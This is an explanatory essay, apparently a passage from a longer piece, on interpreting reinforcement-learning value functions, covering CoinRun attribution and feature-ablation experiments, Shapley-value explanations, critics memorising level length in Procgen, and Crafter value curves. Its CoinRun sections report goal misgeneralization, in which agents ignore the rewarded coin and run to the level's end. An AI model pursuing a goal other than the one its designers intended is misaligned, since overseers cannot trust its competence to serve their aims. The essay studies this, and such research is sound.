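The attribution points to a cause of the second fall other than the real buzzsaw, which someone with only the value curve and the screenshots could easily have blamed. It can do this from a single frame because it uses the network's internals instead of relying on events that coincide. The first error also shows that the estimate can rise without a real coin, since a suitable shape and colour in the right surroundings can be enough.

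The evidence for the buzzsaw error is weaker than it looks. In that frame, most features raised the estimate at some positions and lowered it at others, and a significant part of the attribution did not fit any of the features. The researchers had no good explanation for this and advised care in interpreting such unusual frames. A more direct test would be to repaint the background behind the crouching agent, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the estimate returns to 94%. One edited image would be enough because this network has no memory.

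Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. A longer error might have, even though the actor does not use the value estimate to choose its moves, because the actor and the critic share all but the final layer of the network. Mistakenly detecting a coin or buzzsaw could therefore influence both.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The team then tested whether the features did what their names suggested. They edited the network's weights to remove one feature and counted how often the agent failed.

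If $v$ is the list of channel strengths that defines a feature, the edit replaces the activations $a$ at every position with

$$a - \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

This removes the part of the activations along the feature's direction and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the only two channels had activations of 3 and 5, and the feature consisted entirely of the first, the result would be 0 and 5. Each actual feature consisted mostly of one channel, so the edit was close to disconnecting that channel. The team built this calculation into the weights of the next layer, so that it applied to every frame.

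They tested each version on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the agent had hit:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

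Removing the buzzsaw feature raised buzzsaw deaths from 37 to 1,276, while other failures barely changed. Removing the left-moving enemy feature mainly increased deaths from those enemies, but it also increased deaths from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. Each edit serves as a control for the other, because if any damage to this layer made the agent play worse in general, both edits would have increased both kinds of death.

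The last row shows how often the agent would fail if it could not detect buzzsaws at all. The edit produced only about 39% of that increase in failures, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The display of features is therefore incomplete, because a buzzsaw could affect the value estimate in ways that the buzzsaw feature does not capture.

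The experiment is good evidence that the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, but it tests the value curve only indirectly. Deaths depend on the actor, and the edit changed the input to both the actor and the critic. To test the curve directly, a researcher could pass the same recorded frames through the original and edited networks and compare their value estimates. If the feature explains why the value falls when a buzzsaw appears, the fall should be much smaller in the edited network.

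The team edited only the hazard features, so the results do not show how much the value estimate depends on the coin. Later researchers investigated this by moving the coin.

The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the researchers also used their display to explain a few of these failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The network had no memory of the buzzsaw, so the agent drifted too far to the right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, but stepped off a box onto an enemy.

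These explanations are plausible, and the researchers reported that they could usually work out what had happened. But they described the published examples as cherry-picked, so the examples do not show how often the method can explain a failure. Its success also depended on training the agent on many different levels. When they trained an agent on only 100 levels, the features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

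### What a feature adds to the estimate and to the return

Seeing a buzzsaw lowers the agent's value estimate but raises its actual return, because the agent can avoid a buzzsaw it sees. When the team made buzzsaws invisible, the share of levels in which one killed the agent rose from 0.37% to 32.20%.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define these two effects separately. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the features of a state, such as the contents of each square on a board. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed:

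$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|N|-|C|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[u(C \cup \{i\}) - u(C)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, $C$ is the set revealed so far, and $u(C)$ is the quantity to explain when only those features are known. Beechey and colleagues use two versions of $u$ for values:

- For the estimate, $u(C)$ is the average value estimate over all the states the agent visits that match the known features.
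- For the return, $u(C)$ is the return the agent would actually get if it had to choose its action in this state from the known features alone, and played normally in every other state.

They illustrate the difference with a small version of Mastermind. The agent has three guesses to find a code of two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess costs 1 point. After each guess, a position clue gives the number of letters that are correct and in the right place, and a second clue gives the number that are correct but misplaced. The agent plays perfectly. In the example the code is AB, and the values below follow from the rules:

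| Guess | Value before the guess | Main contributions to the estimate | Main contributions to the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | −1 | Negative, from the empty bottom row | None |
| BA | −0.5 | Negative, from the position clue | Positive, from the position clue |
| AB | 0 | Positive, from the last guess and its clues | Positive, from the last guess and its clues |

The second guess shows the same conflict as the buzzsaw. The position clue after AA is 1, so the code is either AB or BA, and the agent has an even chance of guessing wrong. The clue still helps the agent, but a clue of 0 would have helped more, because the code would then have to be BB.

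A short calculation gives the size of both effects when the position clue is the last feature revealed. If the game continues after AA, a clue of 1 is twice as likely as a clue of 0. The value is −0.5 after a 1 and 0 after a 0, so the average estimate without the clue is −0.33. Learning that the clue is 1 lowers the estimate by 0.17. Without the clue, the agent would guess BA two-thirds of the time and otherwise BB, which cannot be right when the clue is 1. Its expected return would then be −0.83, so seeing the clue raises the return by 0.33, to −0.5. The full Shapley values average many such differences.

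The two contributions can differ even when every estimate is correct, as in this example. A fall in value when a feature appears therefore does not mean that the agent would do better without that information. A flat curve can also mislead. In Tic-Tac-Toe against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so the value is zero in every state and no square contributes to the estimate. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the squares that show the threat contribute strongly to the return, because the agent would lose if it failed to block.

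#### Features that always appear together

Shapley values do not necessarily show which features a network uses. Suppose a coin and a long wall always appear together, in half of all frames. A network outputs 1 when there is a coin and 0 otherwise. With neither feature known, the average estimate is 0.5. Revealing that either is present raises it to 1, because each implies the other. The coin and the wall therefore get equal Shapley values of 0.25, although the network never uses the wall.

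An alternative version fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones. Revealing only the wall then leaves the average at 0.5, so the coin gets the full 0.5 and the wall gets nothing. This shows which feature the network uses, but it requires estimates for frames with only the coin or only the wall. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first version because the second can produce impossible states, for which a network's output may mean little. They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes.

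#### The cost of exact values

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. The Mastermind example has 16 features and therefore 65,536 sets, while a CoinRun image contains 12,288 numbers. To reduce the computation, Beechey and Şimşek trained networks to predict the Shapley values (*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values, the average squared error fell below 0.01.

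Beechey and Şimşek also trained networks for versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training stabilized reliably, but nobody could calculate the exact values to check the results. They add that researchers still need to test whether such explanations help people understand an agent.

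## Ninja and CoinRun with few levels: values that follow memorised level length

When the CoinRun team trained an agent on only 100 levels, the agent's value estimate rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end. The team took this as a sign that the network had memorised the number of steps remaining in each level. A network that does this can closely match the returns without responding to anything that matters for play.

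*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) explains how this can happen. The paper uses Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, which includes a version of CoinRun. Its main example is Ninja, in which the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal somewhere to its right and nothing otherwise.

### Two openings with the same best move

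The example uses two Ninja levels that open with equivalent scenes. The first frames differ only in the background and the colour of the walls, and the best action in both is to move right. But a PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. With γ at 0.999, as in the study, and an agent certain to finish, the values of the two opening frames are

$$10 \times 0.999^{24} = 9.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} = 9.51$$

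The screen shows only part of a level, so the goal is out of sight at the start. The network receives one frame at a time and has no memory, so it cannot count steps. On a new level, its best estimate is the average value of all the levels that might begin this way. If these two levels were the only possibilities and equally common, that average would be 9.64, about 0.13 too low for the first level and 0.13 too high for the second.

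On training levels, the network can remove the error by outputting a higher value when the background is black, as in the first level, than when it is blue, as in the second. The background also varies slightly along each level, so it can indicate how far the agent has come. Training the critic strengthens the network's reliance on any cue that predicts the returns, even one that doesn't affect them, such as background colour.

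An accurate value estimate requires details of the level that the agent does not need to choose an action. Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy-value representation asymmetry. The actor usually shares most of its layers with the critic, as in the CoinRun agent, so it receives the same details and may learn to rely on cues that are useless in a new level.

The difference in length changes the value in the example by only 0.25, or 2.5% of the reward, and failures can change it far more. PPO averaged 7.3 on Ninja's training levels, so it reached the goal in about 73% of episodes. If it finished the first level 60% of the time and always finished the second, the values would be 5.86 and 9.51, and the shorter level would have the lower value. The network may therefore memorise how difficult each level is as well as how long. The true values that Raileanu and Fergus plot don't account for difficulty,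 because they assume an optimal policy.

### Curves over a single level

With γ so close to 1, the correct value for an agent certain to finish rises in almost a straight line, by about 0.01 per step. Raileanu and Fergus plotted the estimates over one level each of Ninja, CoinRun, Climber and Jumper. They included DAAC, their own method, which has separate networks for the actor and the critic:

| Agent | Output | Shape over the level |
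|---|---|---|
| PPO, 200 training levels | Value | Nearly straight rise |
| PPO, 10,000 training levels | Value | No such trend |
| DAAC, 200 training levels | Value | Nearly straight rise |
| DAAC, 200 training levels | Advantage | No clear link to the step number |

A correct estimate would also rise steadily, so the rise isn't an error. It suggests memorisation because the goal is out of view for much of the level, and because the agent trained on 10,000 levels receives the same kind of image but its estimates don't rise in the same way.

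The rise can also be much steeper than discounting alone would produce. If the risk of failure is the same at every step and the agent finishes a 50-step level 73% of the time, the correct value climbs from 6.9 to 10, mostly because the agent has fewer chances to fail as it nears the end. A network would still need some cue to how many steps remain in order to produce this curve.

The advantage barely depends on the length of the level. If standing still for one step only delays the agent, it lowers the return by a thousandth, which is 0.0098 in the shorter Ninja level and 0.0095 in the longer one. Raileanu and Fergus found that the PPO agent's advantage estimates for this action were also very similar in the two levels, although its value estimates differed.

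One level per game is a small sample, but a second check used the first frames of 200 levels. The researchers compared PPO agents trained on different numbers of levels, always including these 200. In general, the more levels an agent had trained on, the less its value estimates varied between the first frames. Visible hazards alone do not explain why the variation shrank, because every agent was tested on the same frames, though they could account for some of the variation itself. The researchers showed this for Climber, Jumper and Ninja because the effect is clearer in those games.

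### Varying the number of training levels

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each game, for 25 million steps each. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on unseen levels but had a larger value loss, the critic's average squared error during training.

This correlation does not show that accurate values harm play, because the number of levels could affect the critic and the actor separately. Over 25 million steps, an agent gets about 125,000 steps per level when it trains on 200 levels, but only 2,500 when it trains on 10,000. With more levels, the critic has less opportunity to memorise any one of them, and the actor trains on more varied situations.

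The CoinRun team ran a similar experiment, training two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers independently judged what share of the features found by the team's attribution method were interpretable. To count as interpretable, a feature had to respond consistently to the same kind of object and affect the value in a way that made sense.

| Training levels | Training levels completed | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable: average (range) |
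|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.96–99.97% | 62–64% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 73–75% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 99.5–99.7% | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 99.4–99.5% | 97–98% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99.4–99.6% | 99.3–99.4% | 84% (70–96%) |

The agents trained on 100 levels almost never failed on those levels, so the correct value there is almost exactly the discounted time to the coin. A critic could match it by memorising only the number of steps remaining. A reader could not tell from such a curve that the same agent fails more than a third of unseen levels.

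The correct value is also close to a countdown for the agents trained on 100,000 levels, since they finish over 99% of levels. But these agents cannot have memorised every level so thoroughly, and they usually cannot see how far away the coin is, so their estimates have to change when something informative comes into view. This probably explains why the team could trace jumps in the value to objects.

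The interpretability ratings are much less reliable than the completion rates. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The raters did not see the number of training levels, but they could partly guess it from how smooth the value curves were. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it. The team described the results as primarily illustrative.

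### Separating the actor from the critic

Researchers can test whether the critic's memorised cues harm the actor by keeping the training levels the same and changing what the two networks share. In DAAC, one network estimates values and a separate policy network chooses actions. The policy network also learns to predict advantages, which gives it a richer training signal than choosing actions alone. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy network to remove information about time by penalising it if another network can tell from its features which of two frames came first.

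| | PPO | DAAC | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja, training levels | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Ninja, unseen levels | 5.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| CoinRun, training levels | 9.4 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| CoinRun, unseen levels | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| All 16 games, unseen levels, relative to PPO | 100 | 162 | 164 |

DAAC's value estimates still rose steadily over a level, yet it played unseen levels better than PPO did. An agent can therefore do better on new levels even if its critic has memorised the time left. But in Ninja, the gap between training and unseen levels grew from 1.4 points to 2.0, so part of the benefit there came from better learning in general rather than less overfitting.

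Raileanu and Fergus also tested a version with separate networks in which the policy network predicted values instead of advantages. It scored lower than DAAC on unseen levels in most games. This is stronger evidence for their account than the correlation, because both versions trained on the same number of levels.

To test the effect of the background directly, the researchers took 1,000 frames from 20 training levels and gave each frame ten other backgrounds. PPO's value estimates changed more than the advantage estimates of DAAC and IDAAC, but advantages are usually much smaller than values, so they have less room to change. The methods did not differ significantly in how much their action probabilities changed. The researchers considered that result inconclusive because some of Ninja's actions have the same effect, so an agent can switch between them without playing differently.

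### Later evidence on the asymmetry

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the asymmetry inside the networks by estimating how much information the features contain about which training level the agent is in. When PPO used separate networks instead of a shared one, the actor's features contained 20% less of this information and the critic's contained 35% more. Raileanu and Fergus's account predicts this result, since a value depends on everything still to come in a level, while the best action often depends only on what is nearby.

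Garcin and colleagues did not confirm the benefit of predicting advantages, which made no noticeable difference to performance in their tests. They also found that training the actor's features to predict values can help if each update uses a large and varied batch of data. They concluded that the useful part is information about value that holds across levels. If so, the damage comes from cues specific to each level rather than from value prediction itself.

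Separate networks may not be necessary either. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, kept a single shared network but updated the critic less often, using more data each time. This improved scores on both training and unseen levels. They also found that critics became more prone to memorising as the number of training levels rose towards 200. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but Raileanu and Fergus compared 200 levels with larger numbers. Both findings could be right if memorising increases with the number of levels until there are too many to memorise.

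Moon and colleagues also improved average scores by lowering the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, which is hard to explain by level length alone. In the Ninja example, this would change the two opening values to 8.87 and 7.78, making the difference between them more than four times as large. If memorised length were the main problem, the change should have made that problem worse in short levels like these.

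Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, proposed that the asymmetry could harm training in a different way, through a critic that cannot tell two levels apart and therefore outputs their average value, which is 9.64 in the Ninja example. If the agent wastes ten steps in the shorter level and finishes in 34, its return is 9.67, which is above the average, so training would make the wasteful actions more likely. A perfect run through the longer level returns 9.51, which is below the average, so training would make those good actions less likely.

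To address this, they gave the critic, but not the actor, the number identifying the training level. Across the 16 Procgen games, one design raised the average return on unseen levels by 21.2% and another raised it by 40.8%. In Ninja, the score rose from 3.39 to 3.98 with the first design and 4.39 with the second. In CoinRun, it rose from 5.76 to 6.35 and 6.80. When they also gave this number to the actor in BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task, performance collapsed on both training and test levels.

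The improvement suggests that the original critics had not fully memorised the levels from images, even with 200 training levels. If they had already recognised every level perfectly from its background, the extra number should have added little. The improvement also shows that level-specific values can help an agent learn when only the critic has access to them. However, the better-performing design has a separate output for each training level, so there is no value curve to plot when the agent plays a new level.

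### Comparing a curve with the time left

A researcher can check for a memorised countdown by plotting the value estimates beside a baseline that depends only on the time left. After a successful episode that ends with a reward $R$, this baseline is $R\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps left. Suppose an estimate in Ninja rises from 9.60 to 9.75 over the 15 steps in which the agent passes an enemy. The baseline rises by the same amount, so the curve gives no evidence of a response to the enemy. If the whole rise came in one step, the baseline would account for only 0.01 of it.

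This formula assumes that the agent always succeeds. If the agent often fails, a better baseline is the average return at each number of steps left, estimated from replays that include the failures. A stricter baseline is a small network trained to predict returns from only the level number and step number. If it matches the critic's accuracy on training levels, that accuracy is not evidence that the critic has learned anything about the objects on the screen.

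A baseline like this can be hard to beat. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog with only the scoreboard and timer visible. It still reached 5,000 points of reward, the score at which they stopped training agents that saw the whole screen. Covering the scoreboard and timer during training raised scores on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

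The next step is to plot curves from both training and unseen levels. The pattern should depend on what the estimate responds to:

| Source of the estimate | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised cues to each level's length | Follows the baseline | Departs from the baseline |
| A visible sign of the time left, such as a progress bar | Follows the baseline | Follows the baseline |
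| Objects that affect the agent's chances | Moves when they appear | Moves when they appear |

A network may combine all three. An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels also fails far more often on new levels, so a lower estimate there may be correct. Comparing the estimates with returns from replays would show whether it is.

A quicker check is to plot the value estimate for each level's first frame against the number of steps the agent then takes to finish. If the first frame gives no information about the level's length, the two should be unrelated on unseen levels, and a clear relationship on training levels would indicate memorisation.

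## CoinRun with the coin moved: which object does the value respond to?

When an agent's value estimate rises near the end of a CoinRun level, the network may be responding to the coin, to the wall that ends the level, or to how far right the agent has come. Training on more levels made it possible to distinguish memorised level length from other explanations, but it does not separate these three, because in the standard game the coin always lies at the far right, next to the wall.

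Researchers can separate the coin from the end of the level by moving the coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. It collected the coin only when it happened to run into it.

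The researchers later called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. The behaviour alone does not show whether the critic still gives the coin a high value or ignores it as the actor does. The first possibility was plausible because the earlier attribution study of CoinRun had found a coin feature that contributed to the value estimate.

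### The curve from one episode

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the project, plotted the value estimate over one whole episode with the coin moved. (The username jbkjr belongs to Jack Koch.) They considered a response to the coin "plausible though not certain". The estimate rose far more when the agent could see that it was about to reach the right-hand wall.

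A reader, adamShimi, agreed that the wall seemed to matter much more, but asked, "Have you tried with multiple rollouts?" A rollout is a recorded episode. Neither author replied in the comments. Multiple rollouts matter most for the coin, because the agent passes it only once in an episode, and an enemy or platform that appears at the same moment could easily cause a small bump in the value.

The rise at the wall is an error whichever goal the agent pursues, because the coin is the only source of reward. Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and the agent has a 60% chance of running into it on the way. Ignoring discounting, the correct value is 0.6 at the start. It rises to 1 if the agent is about to hit the coin, and drops to 0 if the agent passes the coin and will not turn back. In that second case, the correct value is still 0 at the wall, where this critic's estimate rises most.

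### Jacob Hilton's objections

jbkjr and Langosco also used the attribution tools from the earlier study, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues' *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Instead of the one coin feature that these tools had found in ordinary levels, several features now responded to images containing coins, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The coin itself generally no longer raised the value estimate. The post described the analysis of features as somewhat inconclusive.

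In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton, the earlier study's first author, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the attribution results.

The agent from the attribution study was trained on the original CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which does not have the two squares that show the agent's speed. Either the missing squares or the coin's unfamiliar position could therefore have altered the network's response. Testing the same agent on Procgen levels with the coin in its usual place would show how much the version matters.

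Another problem was that the tools keep only the few features that contribute most in the frames supplied, and jbkjr and Langosco supplied frames from the moved-coin levels. If the coin feature still raised the estimate there, but by less than other features, the tools might have left it out. Hilton suggested selecting the features in ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions in the moved-coin levels.

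A weaker contribution from the coin feature could mean that the early layers respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or that the later layers give the same response less weight. Hilton thought both were probably involved.

He also warned against naming features from their example images, because the tools display the frames where each feature is strongest. A feature that responds mainly to platforms and slightly to coins may be strongest where both appear, so coins can turn up in most of its examples. Similarly, one feature in the earlier study had buzzsaws in all its examples, although it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

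These objections don't affect the behavioural result. The team had also tested the agent from the attribution study in the moved-coin levels, and it ignored the coin too. The claim that the coin no longer raises the value is much weaker, because it depends on the version of the game and the choice of features. If the same agent produced the single-episode curve, the missing squares could have affected the curve too.

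### Average values with and without a coin

Most of the same researchers published a test that does not depend on features. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues collected 950 images from four stages of CoinRun levels (beginning, middle, end and after the end), with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's output for each of the eight groups. Both training and testing used the Procgen version, so Hilton's first objection does not apply.

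The average value was much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, judging by 95% confidence intervals.

Discounting alone raises the correct value as the agent approaches the coin, so a higher value near the end is to be expected. The images of the end without a coin are more informative, because if the value depended on seeing the coin, it should have been clearly lower in them than in the images with a coin.

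The test is also better evidence on adamShimi's question than a few more curves would be. In a curve, the coin and the agent's position change together, whereas the groups let researchers compare images from the same stage with and without a visible coin. Those images could still differ in other ways, such as the number of enemies, unless the researchers matched them.

The coin could still have an effect too small for the test to detect, even though the test found no significant difference. If the images were evenly divided, each group contained about 119. If the estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points, on a scale where the coin is worth 100, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The coin would then have to change the value by about 7 points for the test to detect it reliably. If several images came from the same level,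 they would not be independent, and the test would be even less sensitive.

An effect of 3 points, which is how much the estimate rose in the earlier study when the network mistook a background shape for a coin, would therefore usually go undetected. Both results may be correct if the estimate responds slightly to coins and much more to the end of the level. The agents may also differ, since the earlier one trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as the later one.

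### Is it the wall?

The 950 images are better evidence that the value doesn't respond to the coin than that it responds to the wall, because other things also change as the agent approaches the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore ran a test in which the agent could pass through the end wall, and plotted the value estimate over a typical episode of about 120 steps. The estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and was lower once the agent had gone through.

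The table shows what each explanation predicts:

| What the value responds to | Coin visible, compared with no coin | End of the level, compared with the middle | Beyond the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Higher | Similar if no coin is visible | Similar if no coin is visible |
| The end wall | Same | Higher | Lower |
| Distance to the right | Same | Higher | Higher still |
| Result | No significant difference | Much higher | Lower than at the wall, in the plotted episode |

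The wall best explains the changes in the value estimate. However, the agent had never seen the area beyond the wall in training, so the estimate might have fallen there because the screen was unfamiliar.

The researchers also made attribution maps from the slope of the value output with respect to each pixel, a method that can miss effects that have levelled off. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The signs of the effects were hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value, for example), so they considered only the size of each effect. They concluded from the maps alone that the wall appears more important than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

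Erasing only the wall from a frame would be a more direct test, similar to the edits researchers later made in Crafter.

### The actor and the critic disagree

The critic and the actor also responded differently to the permeable wall. The critic gave its highest values to states where the agent was touching the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the true rate is very likely above 97%.

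Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value a location, the wall. Neither had learned to pursue the coin, although the reward depended only on it.

This disagreement is possible because the critic influences the actor only through training. Garcin and colleagues set out the quantity that PPO increases when it updates the actor. Leaving out a small bonus for varied actions, it is the average over the training data of

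$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is an action's new probability divided by its probability before the update, and "clip" keeps this ratio within a narrow range. With ε at 0.2, as in the CoinRun experiment, if an action had a probability of 50% and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 60% doesn't increase the objective any further. The critic's estimates affect the objective only through the advantage estimate, $\hat A_t$.

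In ordinary levels, the actor and the critic can both do well without learning the same thing. If the value estimate is 0.95 and the agent stands still for a step, the temporal-difference error is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.95, or about −0.001. If the agent instead moves one step closer to the coin, the estimate rises enough to make the error about zero. Training therefore favours moving right throughout the level, apart from detours around hazards. Only the critic has to estimate how close the end is, and the wall is a reliable sign of that.

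The two rules conflict only beyond the wall, where neither network had any training data. Moving right there takes the agent further from the place the critic rates highest. This agent's actor and critic share most of their layers, so the disagreement must come from how their separate final layers use the shared features.

Garcin and colleagues also measured how well the features from two consecutive steps identify the action taken between them, in PPO agents playing Procgen games. When the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one, the actor's features contained 23% more of this information and the critic's contained 48% less. This is consistent with the actor learning mostly about movement, but it does not directly explain the CoinRun result.

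The researchers tested a frozen network, so its policy and value estimates could not change. If training had continued with the permeable wall, the disagreement would probably not have lasted. Suppose the estimate fell from 0.95 to 0.60 as the agent went through the wall without receiving a reward. The temporal-difference errors would total about −0.35, and PPO would make moving through the wall less likely. Staying at the wall would earn nothing either, so the critic's estimate there would gradually fall too.

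A value curve therefore may not show what the policy steers the agent toward. In the permeable-wall episode, someone who saw only the curve would think the agent was trying to reach the wall, but the agent moves past it. Langosco and colleagues point out that this could happen even if the critic had learned the true value function. A curve that peaked at the coin in every test level would not guarantee that the actor would stop for it.

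By contrast, a greedy agent with a deep Q-network would stay at the wall if its estimates favoured staying over moving through.

### Replications of the behaviour

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the moved-coin experiment with another actor-critic method, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They trained ten agents from different random starting points on about 100 million levels and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The agents again ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle.

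They also made the coin invisible, which left the agents' average reward almost unchanged. This is strong evidence that the actors barely used the sight of the coin, because the levels and the agents' other abilities were the same in both conditions. A researcher could test the critic the same way, by recording each frame with the coin visible and invisible and subtracting the two value estimates. They reported only rewards, although their network also has a value output.

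Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. With so many levels, the 3.63-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the trained agent might collect more coins just because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The researchers did not examine the critic's estimates.

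These figures also show why a success rate can mislead. A program with no information about the coin collects it almost as often as the agent does, so the agent's 59% success rate is weak evidence that it is looking for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than the baseline predicted. This suggests that the coin had a small influence on the actor, whereas Shah and colleagues found almost none. The agents differed in training method, network and number of levels, any of which might explain the difference.

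Both teams found that a little variation in the coin's position during training changes the agent's behaviour considerably. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, and the agent ignored the coin much less often in the test. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

Agents trained in this way could serve as a control for the 950-image test. Their actors respond to the coin, and their critics probably do too, because the coin's position now affects the reward they should predict. If the test detected a clear effect of the coin in these critics, the lack of a detected effect in the original critic would be much more convincing. If the test found no effect in either, it might be too insensitive.

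## Crafter: testing a falling curve by editing the game state

Moving the coin in CoinRun separated two things that always occur together in ordinary play. In October 2026, Naderi and colleagues did the same on a smaller scale in Crafter, changing one or two features of single states from recorded games and comparing the critic's estimates for the different versions. They ran the experiments because a value curve had fallen almost to zero while the agent was playing well.

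### Twenty-two rewards, each available once

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game on a randomly generated map of 64 by 64 cells. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights zombies and skeletons, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay healthy. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and eating a cow. Each gives a reward of 1, but only the first time the agent completes it in an episode. The agent also loses 0.1 of reward for each health point it loses and gains 0.1 for each one it recovers, and its health can't exceed nine.

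Many achievements depend on earlier ones. To collect a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe. To make the pickaxe, it needs a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. It can collect iron only with a stone pickaxe.

Naderi and colleagues trained their agent with PPO in Craftax-Classic, a much faster rewrite of Crafter that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues presented in *Craftax* (2024). At each step the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing the 7 by 9 grid of cells around it, its inventory, and its health, food, water and energy. It has no memory of earlier steps.

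The frozen agent completed most achievements in nearly every episode, but in the training log it collected a diamond in only 30.5% of episodes and ate a ripe plant in only 20.3%. Matthews and colleagues found that the same two achievements were the hardest across ten training runs of an agent with memory.

### Why the curve falls

The estimate starts high and drops quickly as the agent collects achievements. By step 300 the agent has almost all of them, but not the diamond, and the estimate is close to zero. The estimate stays there until around step 610, when the agent finds a diamond and the estimate rises briefly. Markers on the curve show each reward, so readers can match the falls to rewards, which they could not do with the early Atari plots.

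Naderi and colleagues found the fall surprising, but a correct value function would fall too, because each achievement pays only once. Suppose an agent collects ten achievements in the first 50 steps, one every five steps, and ten more over the next 250, one every 25 steps. With γ at 0.99, and ignoring health and the two hardest achievements, the correct values are:

| Step | Achievements collected | Correct value |
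|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 175 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 275 | 19 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 20 | 0 |

The flat stretch is also expected. At step 300 the diamond in the plotted episode was still about 310 steps away, so discounting would reduce its reward to 0.04 even if the agent were certain to find it. A near-zero estimate there doesn't mean the network predicts that the agent won't find a diamond.

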